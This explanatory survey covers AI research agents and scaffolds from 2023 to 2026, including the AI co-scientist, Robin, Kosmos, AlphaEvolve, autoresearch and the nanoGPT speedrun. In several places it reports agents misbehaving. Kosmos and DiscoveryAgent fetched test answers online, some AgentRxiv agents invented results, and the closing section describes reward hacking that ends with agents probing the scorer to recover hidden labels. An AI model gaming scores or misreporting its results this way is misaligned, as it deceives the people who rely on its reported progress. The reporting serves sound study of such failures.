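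One success in three is also not the system's success rate, because people had already discarded weaker outputs. Yamada and colleagues selected papers that fitted the workshop's theme and were correctly formatted, and they checked that the code ran without errors and correctly carried out the proposed idea. They argue that this selection only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with others. That is true, but anyone who wanted only the good papers would still have to find them.

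## Teams of agents working with laboratories, 2025–2026

The AI Scientist could run its own experiments because they were computer programs. Questions about drugs or bacteria require growing cells, adding compounds and measuring what happens. From 2025, most scaffolds for biology therefore had agents read, propose and analyse while people or robots did the bench work. These scaffolds also split the reading and proposing among several model instances with different instructions. A laboratory result is stronger evidence for an idea than a reviewer's score, but people usually chose which proposals to test, so the results cover only a selection.

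### The AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, which is unrelated to the chemistry system Coscientist, takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes seven kinds of agent, which all run on Gemini 2.0 and differ only in their instructions and tools.

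| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Turns the goal into a plan, keeps a queue of tasks and decides which agents run next |
| Generation | Searches for papers and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis, first from memory, then with a literature search, and checks its assumptions one by one |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings |
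| Proximity | Measures how similar hypotheses are, to group near-duplicates and match like with like |
| Evolution | Combines, simplifies or reworks the best hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Summarises recurring criticisms for the other agents and writes the final overview |

A new hypothesis goes to the reflection agent for review and then enters a tournament with a rating of 1,200. When the queue is empty, the supervisor schedules more matches, and if the hypotheses have stopped improving, it calls the evolution agent. A reworked hypothesis enters the tournament alongside the original, so a good idea isn't lost if its revision is worse.

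The scaffold adds the meta-review agent's summary to the other agents' instructions. This is the only way the system learns during a run, as the model is not retrained. Suppose the goal is a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not get from the blood into the brain. The summary can then include an instruction for the reflection agent to check this every time. The scientist can also add hypotheses and reviews, or change the goal.

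### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

No evaluator can score a hypothesis about leukaemia, so the ranking agent relies on the model's judgment. For the leading hypotheses, the model writes out a debate between experts over several turns and then names a winner. Weaker ones get a single short comparison. The scaffold converts the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

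$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and after the match its rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far a single match can move a rating.

With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, a new hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{0.5}) \approx 0.24$ against one rated 1,400. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.76 \approx 24$ points and rises to 1,224, while the other falls to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

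The rating measures how often the model picks a hypothesis over others, which may not match the hypothesis's quality. Gottweis and colleagues checked this on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. On 203 open research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, but the only measure of quality there was the system's own rating.

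In a small blind test, specialists ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 of the specialists' own research goals. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the preference for it was slight, since random ranking would average 2.5.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested the agents separately. The clearest benefit came from literature search. The reflection agent gave a set of already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The evolution agent's revisions raised accuracy on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the revisions may have made no difference there.

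### Leukaemia, liver fibrosis and bacteria

The first laboratory test looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists picked five of the co-scientist's 30 top candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. An earlier clinical trial had tested binimetinib against this leukaemia with limited success, but the co-scientist proposed it for a different group, patients who had not yet been treated.

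In a harder test, the co-scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved cell growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, control without leukaemia | 180 |
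| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, but the control cells were more sensitive to KIRA6 than two of the four leukaemia lines. The co-scientist had proposed KIRA6 particularly for leukaemias with the FLT3-ITD mutation, yet MOLM-13, which carries that mutation, responded least. The experiment therefore supports the choice of compound better than it supports the reasoning behind it. KIRA6 is also an odd candidate for repurposing because it had no human safety data, according to the co-scientist's own review.

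The co-scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five had a stronger effect in MOLM-13 cells than expected from the drugs' separate effects, three did in KG-1a cells, and two did in both. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results justify only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that cell experiments then supported.

Experts selected three of the targets the co-scientist proposed for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. All three affect which genes are active. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory, without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment. When *New Scientist* covered the work in 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the drugs were already well known to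 counter fibrosis.

The third test is the best known. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread by building their own protein shells, but they need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces had reached very different species. Their answer, unpublished at the time, was that the shells can attach to tails from many kinds of phage, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The co-scientist produced the same explanation as its top hypothesis in two days.

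However, *New Scientist* later pointed out that the co-scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the group about how these elements steal phage tails. Penadés replied that the pieces of the answer were already in print but that the system had put them together. The remaining step was to realize that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell. The group had originally thought that they could only use tails from phages in the same cell, and the co-scientist may have found the answer partly because it did not start from that assumption. This is still useful, but it is a much smaller advance than discovering the mechanism from scratch, and it is a single question that the researchers chose because they knew the answer.

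In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and experts took about three hours to select candidates. The other two studies needed similar amounts of expert time, excluding laboratory work. Gottweis and colleagues do not report what share of the co-scientist's individual statements were correct. Nine cancer specialists rated 78 of its drug proposals favourably, but only after a clinician had removed the implausible ones. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was opening the system to individual researchers.

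### The Virtual Lab

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, describes a scaffold in which agents work through meetings. One GPT-4o instance acted as principal investigator and chose an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. Another instance acted as critic. In a team meeting, the investigator opens, each specialist contributes, the critic objects, and the investigator summarises before the next round. For a job such as writing code, one specialist works with only the critic. The scaffold can also run the same meeting several times in parallel and merge the answers.

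The agents' task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. They decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. They designed a pipeline from existing programs: a protein language model suggested mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted the structure of the mutated nanobody bound to the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. Four rounds of mutation produced 92 designs.

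The human researcher wrote about 1% of the words in the discussions, but those words set the agenda for every meeting, and people also ran the pipeline and made and tested the proteins. More than 90% of the designs yielded soluble protein. Two showed improved binding to a recent variant, JN.1 or KP.3, and still bound the original virus's spike protein. Binding is only an early step towards a treatment, since a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping an infection. The laboratory tests checked only the designs, so the study has no accuracy figure for the agents' statements.

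### Robin

The co-scientist and the Virtual Lab stop after making their proposals. Robin, from FutureHouse, also uses the experimental results to plan the next experiment. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

1. Crow, a literature agent based on PaperQA2, answers questions about the disease. Robin lists ten possible mechanisms and a laboratory test for each.
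2. A judge model compares these in pairs. The winner was to help the cells behind the retina's light sensors clear away debris.
3. Robin proposes 30 existing drugs, and Falcon, a second literature agent, writes a long report on each. The judge ranks them.
4. People choose from the top of the list and run the test.
5. Finch, a data-analysis agent, can analyse the results up to ten times and combine its conclusions.
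6. Robin suggests follow-up experiments and a new set of drugs.

Robin's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each candidate $i$ has a strength $s_i$ and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

With $s = 10^{R/400}$, this is the Elo formula. Unlike Elo, Robin fits all the strengths at once, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. The scaffold samples 300 of the 435 possible pairs of thirty drugs.

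On average, 7.25 of the judge's ten highest-ranked hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. Some agreement was to be expected, because a model had written the judge's instructions from experts' choices. When given the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

In the first round, people tested the top five candidates. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, was one that helped. Robin's literature search had included a paper reporting this effect in human retinal cells. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers then measured gene activity in treated cells, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

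The second round produced ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which is already used to treat glaucoma in Japan. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in debris clearance, while a person's analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysis also subtracted background signal, but there was so little of it that this step probably doesn't explain the gap. Both analyses found an increase, but whether a drug is worth pursuing often depends on the size of the effect. Ripasudil also appeared to work better than Y-27632, but Ghareeb and colleagues used it at five times the concentration and acknowledge that a proper comparison needs more doses.

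Besides doing the pipetting, people replaced the retinal debris that Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get, and experts had to write detailed instructions for Finch. Robin began as an agent that chose its own tools, but it nearly always called them in the same order, so Ghareeb and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed program that calls the literature and analysis agents.

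*Nature* published the Robin and co-scientist papers on the same day in May 2026. The Robin paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), adds a second effective compound, KL001. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) also reports a test in cells taken directly from human retinas, which are more realistic than the long-lived cell line used in 2025. Neither drug has yet been shown to help patients with the disease. Critics called the idea obvious in retrospect, and Andrew White of FutureHouse replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that what matters is whether it eventually helps patients.

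### Kosmos

Robin's agents pass reports along a fixed route, which becomes awkward when a project involves hundreds of analyses. Kosmos (Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025), from FutureHouse's commercial spin-out Edison Scientific, gives its agents a shared record instead. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal. In each cycle, literature and data-analysis agents work in parallel and add their findings to the record, a structured "world model" that the scaffold uses to set the next cycle's tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average its agents read about 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in the final report links to the code or paper that supports it.

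These links made it possible to check the reports line by line. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three of them:

| Type of statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the statements were interpretations, so that figure is rough. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent can rerun code or reread a paper but has no similar way to check what the findings mean together. Errors in interpretation also matter most, since a report's main conclusions are mostly interpretations.

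Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings from Kosmos. Three reproduced results that human researchers had already reached but that Kosmos could not access during the run, and four were new. In one of the new findings, genetic data suggest that higher blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring in the heart. Kosmos runs no laboratory experiments, so its evidence comes from existing data. Scientists who worked with it estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that a long run did about six months of their own work.

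Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) later tested how easy it was to audit Kosmos's records. They changed some claims in a Kosmos report to exaggerate its results and had coding agents look for the changes. One false claim raised a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors found it, because the true value was in a separate file that the relevant summary only pointed to. A shared record can therefore be good enough for agents to coordinate their work but still hard to check. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping such records consistent between agents as an open problem.

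### Handing the bench work to robots

In 2023, Coscientist showed that a model could write programs for a laboratory robot, although people still moved the plates. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment in which GPT-5 designed reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The goal was to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells.

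GPT-5 proposed plates of reactions, and a program checked that the laboratory could physically carry them out. Robots then mixed the ingredients and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the data to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, about 40% below the previous best of $698. People still prepared and loaded the reagents and oversaw the equipment.

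This loop needed so little human judgment because its goal was a number that the laboratory could measure. The robots' experiments also tested the model's proposals directly, so experts didn't need to grade its statements. The result covers one protein and one production system, and other proteins may need different mixtures. Even with robots, someone would still have to decide, as in the Robin project, whether clearing debris from cells is a sensible stand-in for saving a patient's sight.

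### When several agents beat one

None of these laboratory studies shows that a team was necessary. They compare the complete system with a plain model or with nothing, so the gain might come from the extra computation, the search tools or the expert selection. Two other studies examine teamwork more directly.

*AgentRxiv* gave copies of Agent Laboratory a shared archive where they could post reports and read one another's. The agents had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. The model scored 70.2% with no special method. Agents that could not read earlier reports stopped improving at about 73.8%, while those that could reached 78.2%. Three groups working in parallel and sharing reports reached 79.8%.

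Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping and reading earlier work, which a single group can also do. The extra groups mainly saved time, but they raised the total cost. The archive can also spread mistakes, because the agents sometimes reported invented results. More recent systems have similar archives. For example, in ClawInstitute, which Zitnik Lab (2026) runs at Harvard Medical School, agents develop ideas together on shared research boards.

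*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. The agents in a team either worked independently, had a director that assigned and checked their work, discussed the task as equals, or had both a director and discussion. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and similar computing budgets.

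| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which splits into separate questions | 81% better with a director |
| Searching the web | 9% better with discussion among equals, almost no gain with a director |
| Planning how to craft objects in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

These are relative changes, so an 81% gain would take a score of 35% to about 63%. On the planning task, messages between agents used computation that a single agent could spend on the problem, and no agent could see the whole plan. Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Teams with a director amplified them 4.4 times, which is less because the director could catch some mistakes before combining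 the results.

The tasks were much shorter than a research project, but the distinction carries over fairly well. Robin's reports on 30 drugs are separate jobs, so agents can write them in parallel. Deciding what to do after the first round of results depends on all of those results, so splitting the decision between agents would probably make it worse. The 45% threshold is less likely to last, because it comes from a particular set of models and tasks.

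Queen and colleagues compared newer systems on two longer problems. The first was to build a program that classifies variable stars from their changing brightness. DiscoveryAgent, in which a director sends work to specialist agents, scored 86.2%, Kosmos 85.1%, and a single coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal 84.1%. The second was to predict how mutations affect proteins. DiscoveryAgent's predictions when it ran alone had a median correlation of 0.531 with the measured effects, compared with 0.530 for the best single coding agent. Kosmos has no score on this problem because it retrieved the answers from the internet. An earlier DiscoveryAgent run had also downloaded test data, and the researchers had to go back to a saved checkpoint and block the source.

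When a scientist experienced in protein modelling chose DiscoveryAgent's hypotheses between rounds, the correlation rose to 0.551, significantly higher than for the unattended run or the single coding agents. In this test of one scientist on one problem, the scientist's direction helped more than using a team of agents did.

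## Improving code against an automatic score, 2023–2026

GPT-5 could plan its protein experiments with little human judgment because Ginkgo's laboratory returned a number for every mixture. Many software problems can also be scored this way, and running a program is usually much quicker than making a protein. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator to score each version. A language model proposes changes, and the scaffold runs each new version and keeps the ones that score well, sometimes repeating this cycle millions of times.

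The person still makes the most important choice by choosing the evaluator, which defines what counts as better. The approach suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an early success of this kind from Google DeepMind. The researchers applied it to problems including online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go straight into a bin with enough room. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The model wrote only the rule that picks the bin, and people wrote the rest of the program.

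1. The scaffold keeps a store of programs with their scores. The store has separate groups, called islands, so that one early success cannot take over the whole search. Every four hours, the scaffold empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one.
2. It picks an island and draws two parent programs from it, favouring high scores and, among programs with the same scores, short ones.
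3. It shows the model both parents in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, followed by the empty heading of version 2. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a fixed set of inputs. Programs that crash, run too long or break the rules go no further.
5. The scaffold puts the new program and its scores in the parents' island, where it can become a parent itself.

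The model does not learn during any of this. Its suggestions improve because the examples it sees improve.

Here is one round with invented parents, bins that hold 10 units, and two short sequences of items. Each score is the number of bins used, so lower is better.

| Rule for choosing a bin | Items 6, 5, 3, 4, 2 | Items 6, 5, 4, 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: the fullest bin with enough room | 3 | 2 | 5 |
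| Parent: the emptiest bin already in use | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Child: a bin that the item fills exactly, or failing that the emptiest bin in use | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first sequence, the 6 and the 5 need separate bins. The "fullest bin" rule puts the 3 with the 6, which leaves a gap of one unit that no later item can fill. The 4 then goes with the 5, and the 2 needs a third bin. The child puts the 3 with the 5 instead, so the 4 and the 2 fill the two bins exactly. The child has the best total and goes into the store. Most real rounds produce nothing useful, which is why FunSearch needed about a million model calls per problem.

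The rules FunSearch found were more elaborate but worked similarly. They used the tightest bin only if the fit was very close, and otherwise left a larger gap that a later item might fill. On one set of test sequences with 5,000 items, the best rule used 0.68% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.98% for the "fullest bin" rule.

FunSearch also wrote a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines can wrap around the edges). A computer can verify the result by checking every set of three points.

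### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch wrote single Python functions of perhaps twenty lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), uses the same loop but edits whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. The prompt can include earlier programs, their scores and background on the problem. The Gemini models usually reply with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The evaluator can return several scores, and it can run quick tests first to reject bad programs before running slower ones. With stronger models and fuller prompts, AlphaEvolve needed thousands of model calls, where FunSearch had needed millions.

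AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement on this for complex matrices in 56 years. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

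Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it wrote faster code for one operation, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. At Google's scale, even these small percentages save a lot of money. Novikov and colleagues tested the system on two tasks with parts removed and found that results got worse without the store of earlier programs, so the gains did not come from the models alone.

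### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler scaffold called autoresearch. It has no islands and keeps only the best program so far. A coding agent works with three files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent must not change it. The second trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions in plain English.

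```
best = the starting training file
repeat:
    new = the agent's edit of best
    train a model with new for 5 minutes
    measure the model on text it has not seen
    if it did better than best: best = new
    otherwise: discard new
```

The measure is bits per byte. If the unseen text has $B$ bytes and the model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to each token $x_i$ after the ones before it, then

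$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score comparable between models that split text differently. The fixed five minutes forces a tradeoff between the size of the network and how much text it can train on. A change that helps in five minutes could still be a poor choice for a training run of several weeks.

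Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). That result is better evidence than the original scores, because the agent had chosen the changes using a smaller model. Most of the changes were modest, such as adjusted constants in the training method. Some of the agent's gains were luck, because they came from changing the random seed.

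The loop works on other programs too. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web-page templates. It found dozens of small optimisations that made Liquid 53% faster, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

### Is this research or tuning?

Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically choose a model's design and settings. He replied that the older methods for designing networks were far weaker than a language model, which can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

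*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with classical methods on Karpathy's task. A program extracted 14 settings from the training file, such as the network's depth and the size of its training steps, and people set a range for each. The classical methods and some of the language models could change only those settings, while other language models could rewrite the whole file. Each method had 24 hours of five-minute training runs, and the researchers repeated this three times. The starting score was about 0.991.

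| Who chooses the changes | What they can change | Best bits per byte, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
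| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

Qwen did worse than random choice when it could change only the 14 settings, because it kept making tiny adjustments in one small region. It did much better when it could edit code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models did not match the best classical method. But Opus 4.6 was behind TPE by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

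The best result came from combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES records which settings have worked well together and draws new ones nearby. In 30% of the training runs, the scaffold showed the CMA-ES proposal and statistics to the model, which could change the proposal. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 133,143 tokens and the model rounded it to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. The model also switched to a form of attention that needs less memory, which CMA-ES could have found only by trial and error. When Qwen decided 80% of the runs, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

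Autoresearch is arguably a form of tuning, because TPE reached the same score by adjusting 14 existing settings, without writing any code. If the agent had discovered something important about training this model, adjusting those settings would probably not have matched its score.

However, people had already done much of the work for TPE by writing a training file whose settings were worth adjusting and choosing sensible ranges for them, whereas the agent had to find out for itself what to change. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of a public speed contest, and it made helpful changes to the network's design. A search over the original 14 settings could not have found these changes, although the ideas came from people.

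Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that automating the field may not require many original ideas. He thinks AI has advanced mainly by scaling up a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it, with only an occasional new idea such as the transformer. One sign that models are getting good at this routine work comes from a task in which Anthropic's models speed up the training of a small language model on ordinary processors. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

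That argument covers only work that has a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that agents can't choose a set of hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by trying to raise a score. Most of what the agents did in autoresearch looks like tuning. The scaffold allows for more, but there may not be much else to find in a five-minute run of a small model.

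### The nanoGPT optimizer speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a longer contest, which gives agents more room to try ideas. People compete to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. METR (2026) listed four records credited to AI agents by April 2026. People had contributed much deeper changes, including Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights). Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon.

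One track of the contest is only about this rule. The model, with 124 million parameters, and the data are fixed. Competitors may change the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate, and they try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. The AI company Prime Intellect used this track to compare 18 models in August 2026, in 153 runs of up to about nine days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the rules:

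- Each agent has eight processors, the training script and a rulebook, but no internet access. It knows that a better method exists.
- It starts from a tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps. The human record is 2,600, though the contest's organisers had not yet accepted that claim.
- To claim a record, the agent must train its method eight times with random seeds that it cannot change. The average loss must be below 3.27859, a margin that a method no better than 3.28 would clear by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

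If an agent gets down to $s$ steps, the share of the human gain that it has recovered is

$$\frac{3290-s}{3290-2600}.$$

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of every model, including these:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of human gain | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
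| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 recovered about 41% of the human gain on the first day and another 41% over the following week. This is a large change from 2024, when agents gained little from extra time. The ranking of models with similar results is less reliable, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, and two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day. The runs also had different lengths, although Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal budgets.

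Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the best models tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful method because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together. Many agents also measured the noise themselves and found that even runs with the same seed gave slightly different results.

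None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, which the models could have remembered from training. An earlier experiment, reported in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), shows this reliance on existing work more clearly. Claude Code and Codex ran about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May, with internet access. Claude reached 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990, but it relied heavily on methods people were posting at the time. When every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

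Fable 5's 81.7% therefore measures how much of a known improvement an agent can rediscover and combine, starting from a deliberately ordinary method. A contest with a stronger starting point might give a much lower figure. Prime Intellect mentions that agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology. In July, METR (2026) similarly argued that agents in such tests may find good solutions to textbook problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

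### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The speedrun was already a popular contest when agents joined it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues instead gave agents a problem from AI safety research (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, 2026). People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the problem is to train the strong model on those labels without it just copying the mistakes.

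The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained by the method} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on test examples. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time with correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

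Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days. They could propose any method, run experiments, and share findings and code. Their best PGR was 0.97, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different broad direction. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and made slower progress.

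Some of the methods resemble the student's idea of skipping pictures that are probably mislabelled. In one, the scaffold represents each example by the strong model's internal activity and checks whether similar examples have the same weak label. It then trains only on the half of the examples whose labels do best on this check and a few related signals. This method alone reached 0.75.

The comparison with people shows that the agents made quick progress, but not that they are better researchers. The people only tuned existing methods. The agents started with the people's code, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes their five days as "further" days after the people's seven. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

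Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The best method also worked for judging mathematical answers and computer programs. The other worked for mathematics but not for programs, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for programs. The researchers also adapted one of the stronger methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training data, but the gain of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the model's own preferences, but the result leaves open whether the agents' methods are useful at full scale.

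A later study had more success with transfer. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

### Higher scores without real improvement

An agent that works towards a score may raise it in a way that has nothing to do with the purpose of the research. This is usually called reward hacking. It involves a flaw in the task itself, and Wen and colleagues documented several cases. Selection error is a different problem, which affects any search that keeps the highest measured score and can mislead a scaffold even if the agent does nothing wrong.

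In the mathematics task, the student had to judge whether proposed answers were correct. An agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. It raised its score by counting answers, without using the weak teacher's labels or the strong student's abilities, so it learned nothing about training a strong model with a weak one.

For the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so again they didn't need the teacher. Other agents picked the random seed that happened to give the best result, used the resulting model to help train the next one, and repeated the process.

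The cleverest case used the scoring system itself. The correct test labels were outside the agents' reach, but the system returned a PGR for every set of predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 test examples and the agent changes its prediction for just one of them. With the accuracies in the earlier example, the PGR moves by

$$\frac{0.001}{0.80-0.60} = 0.005.$$

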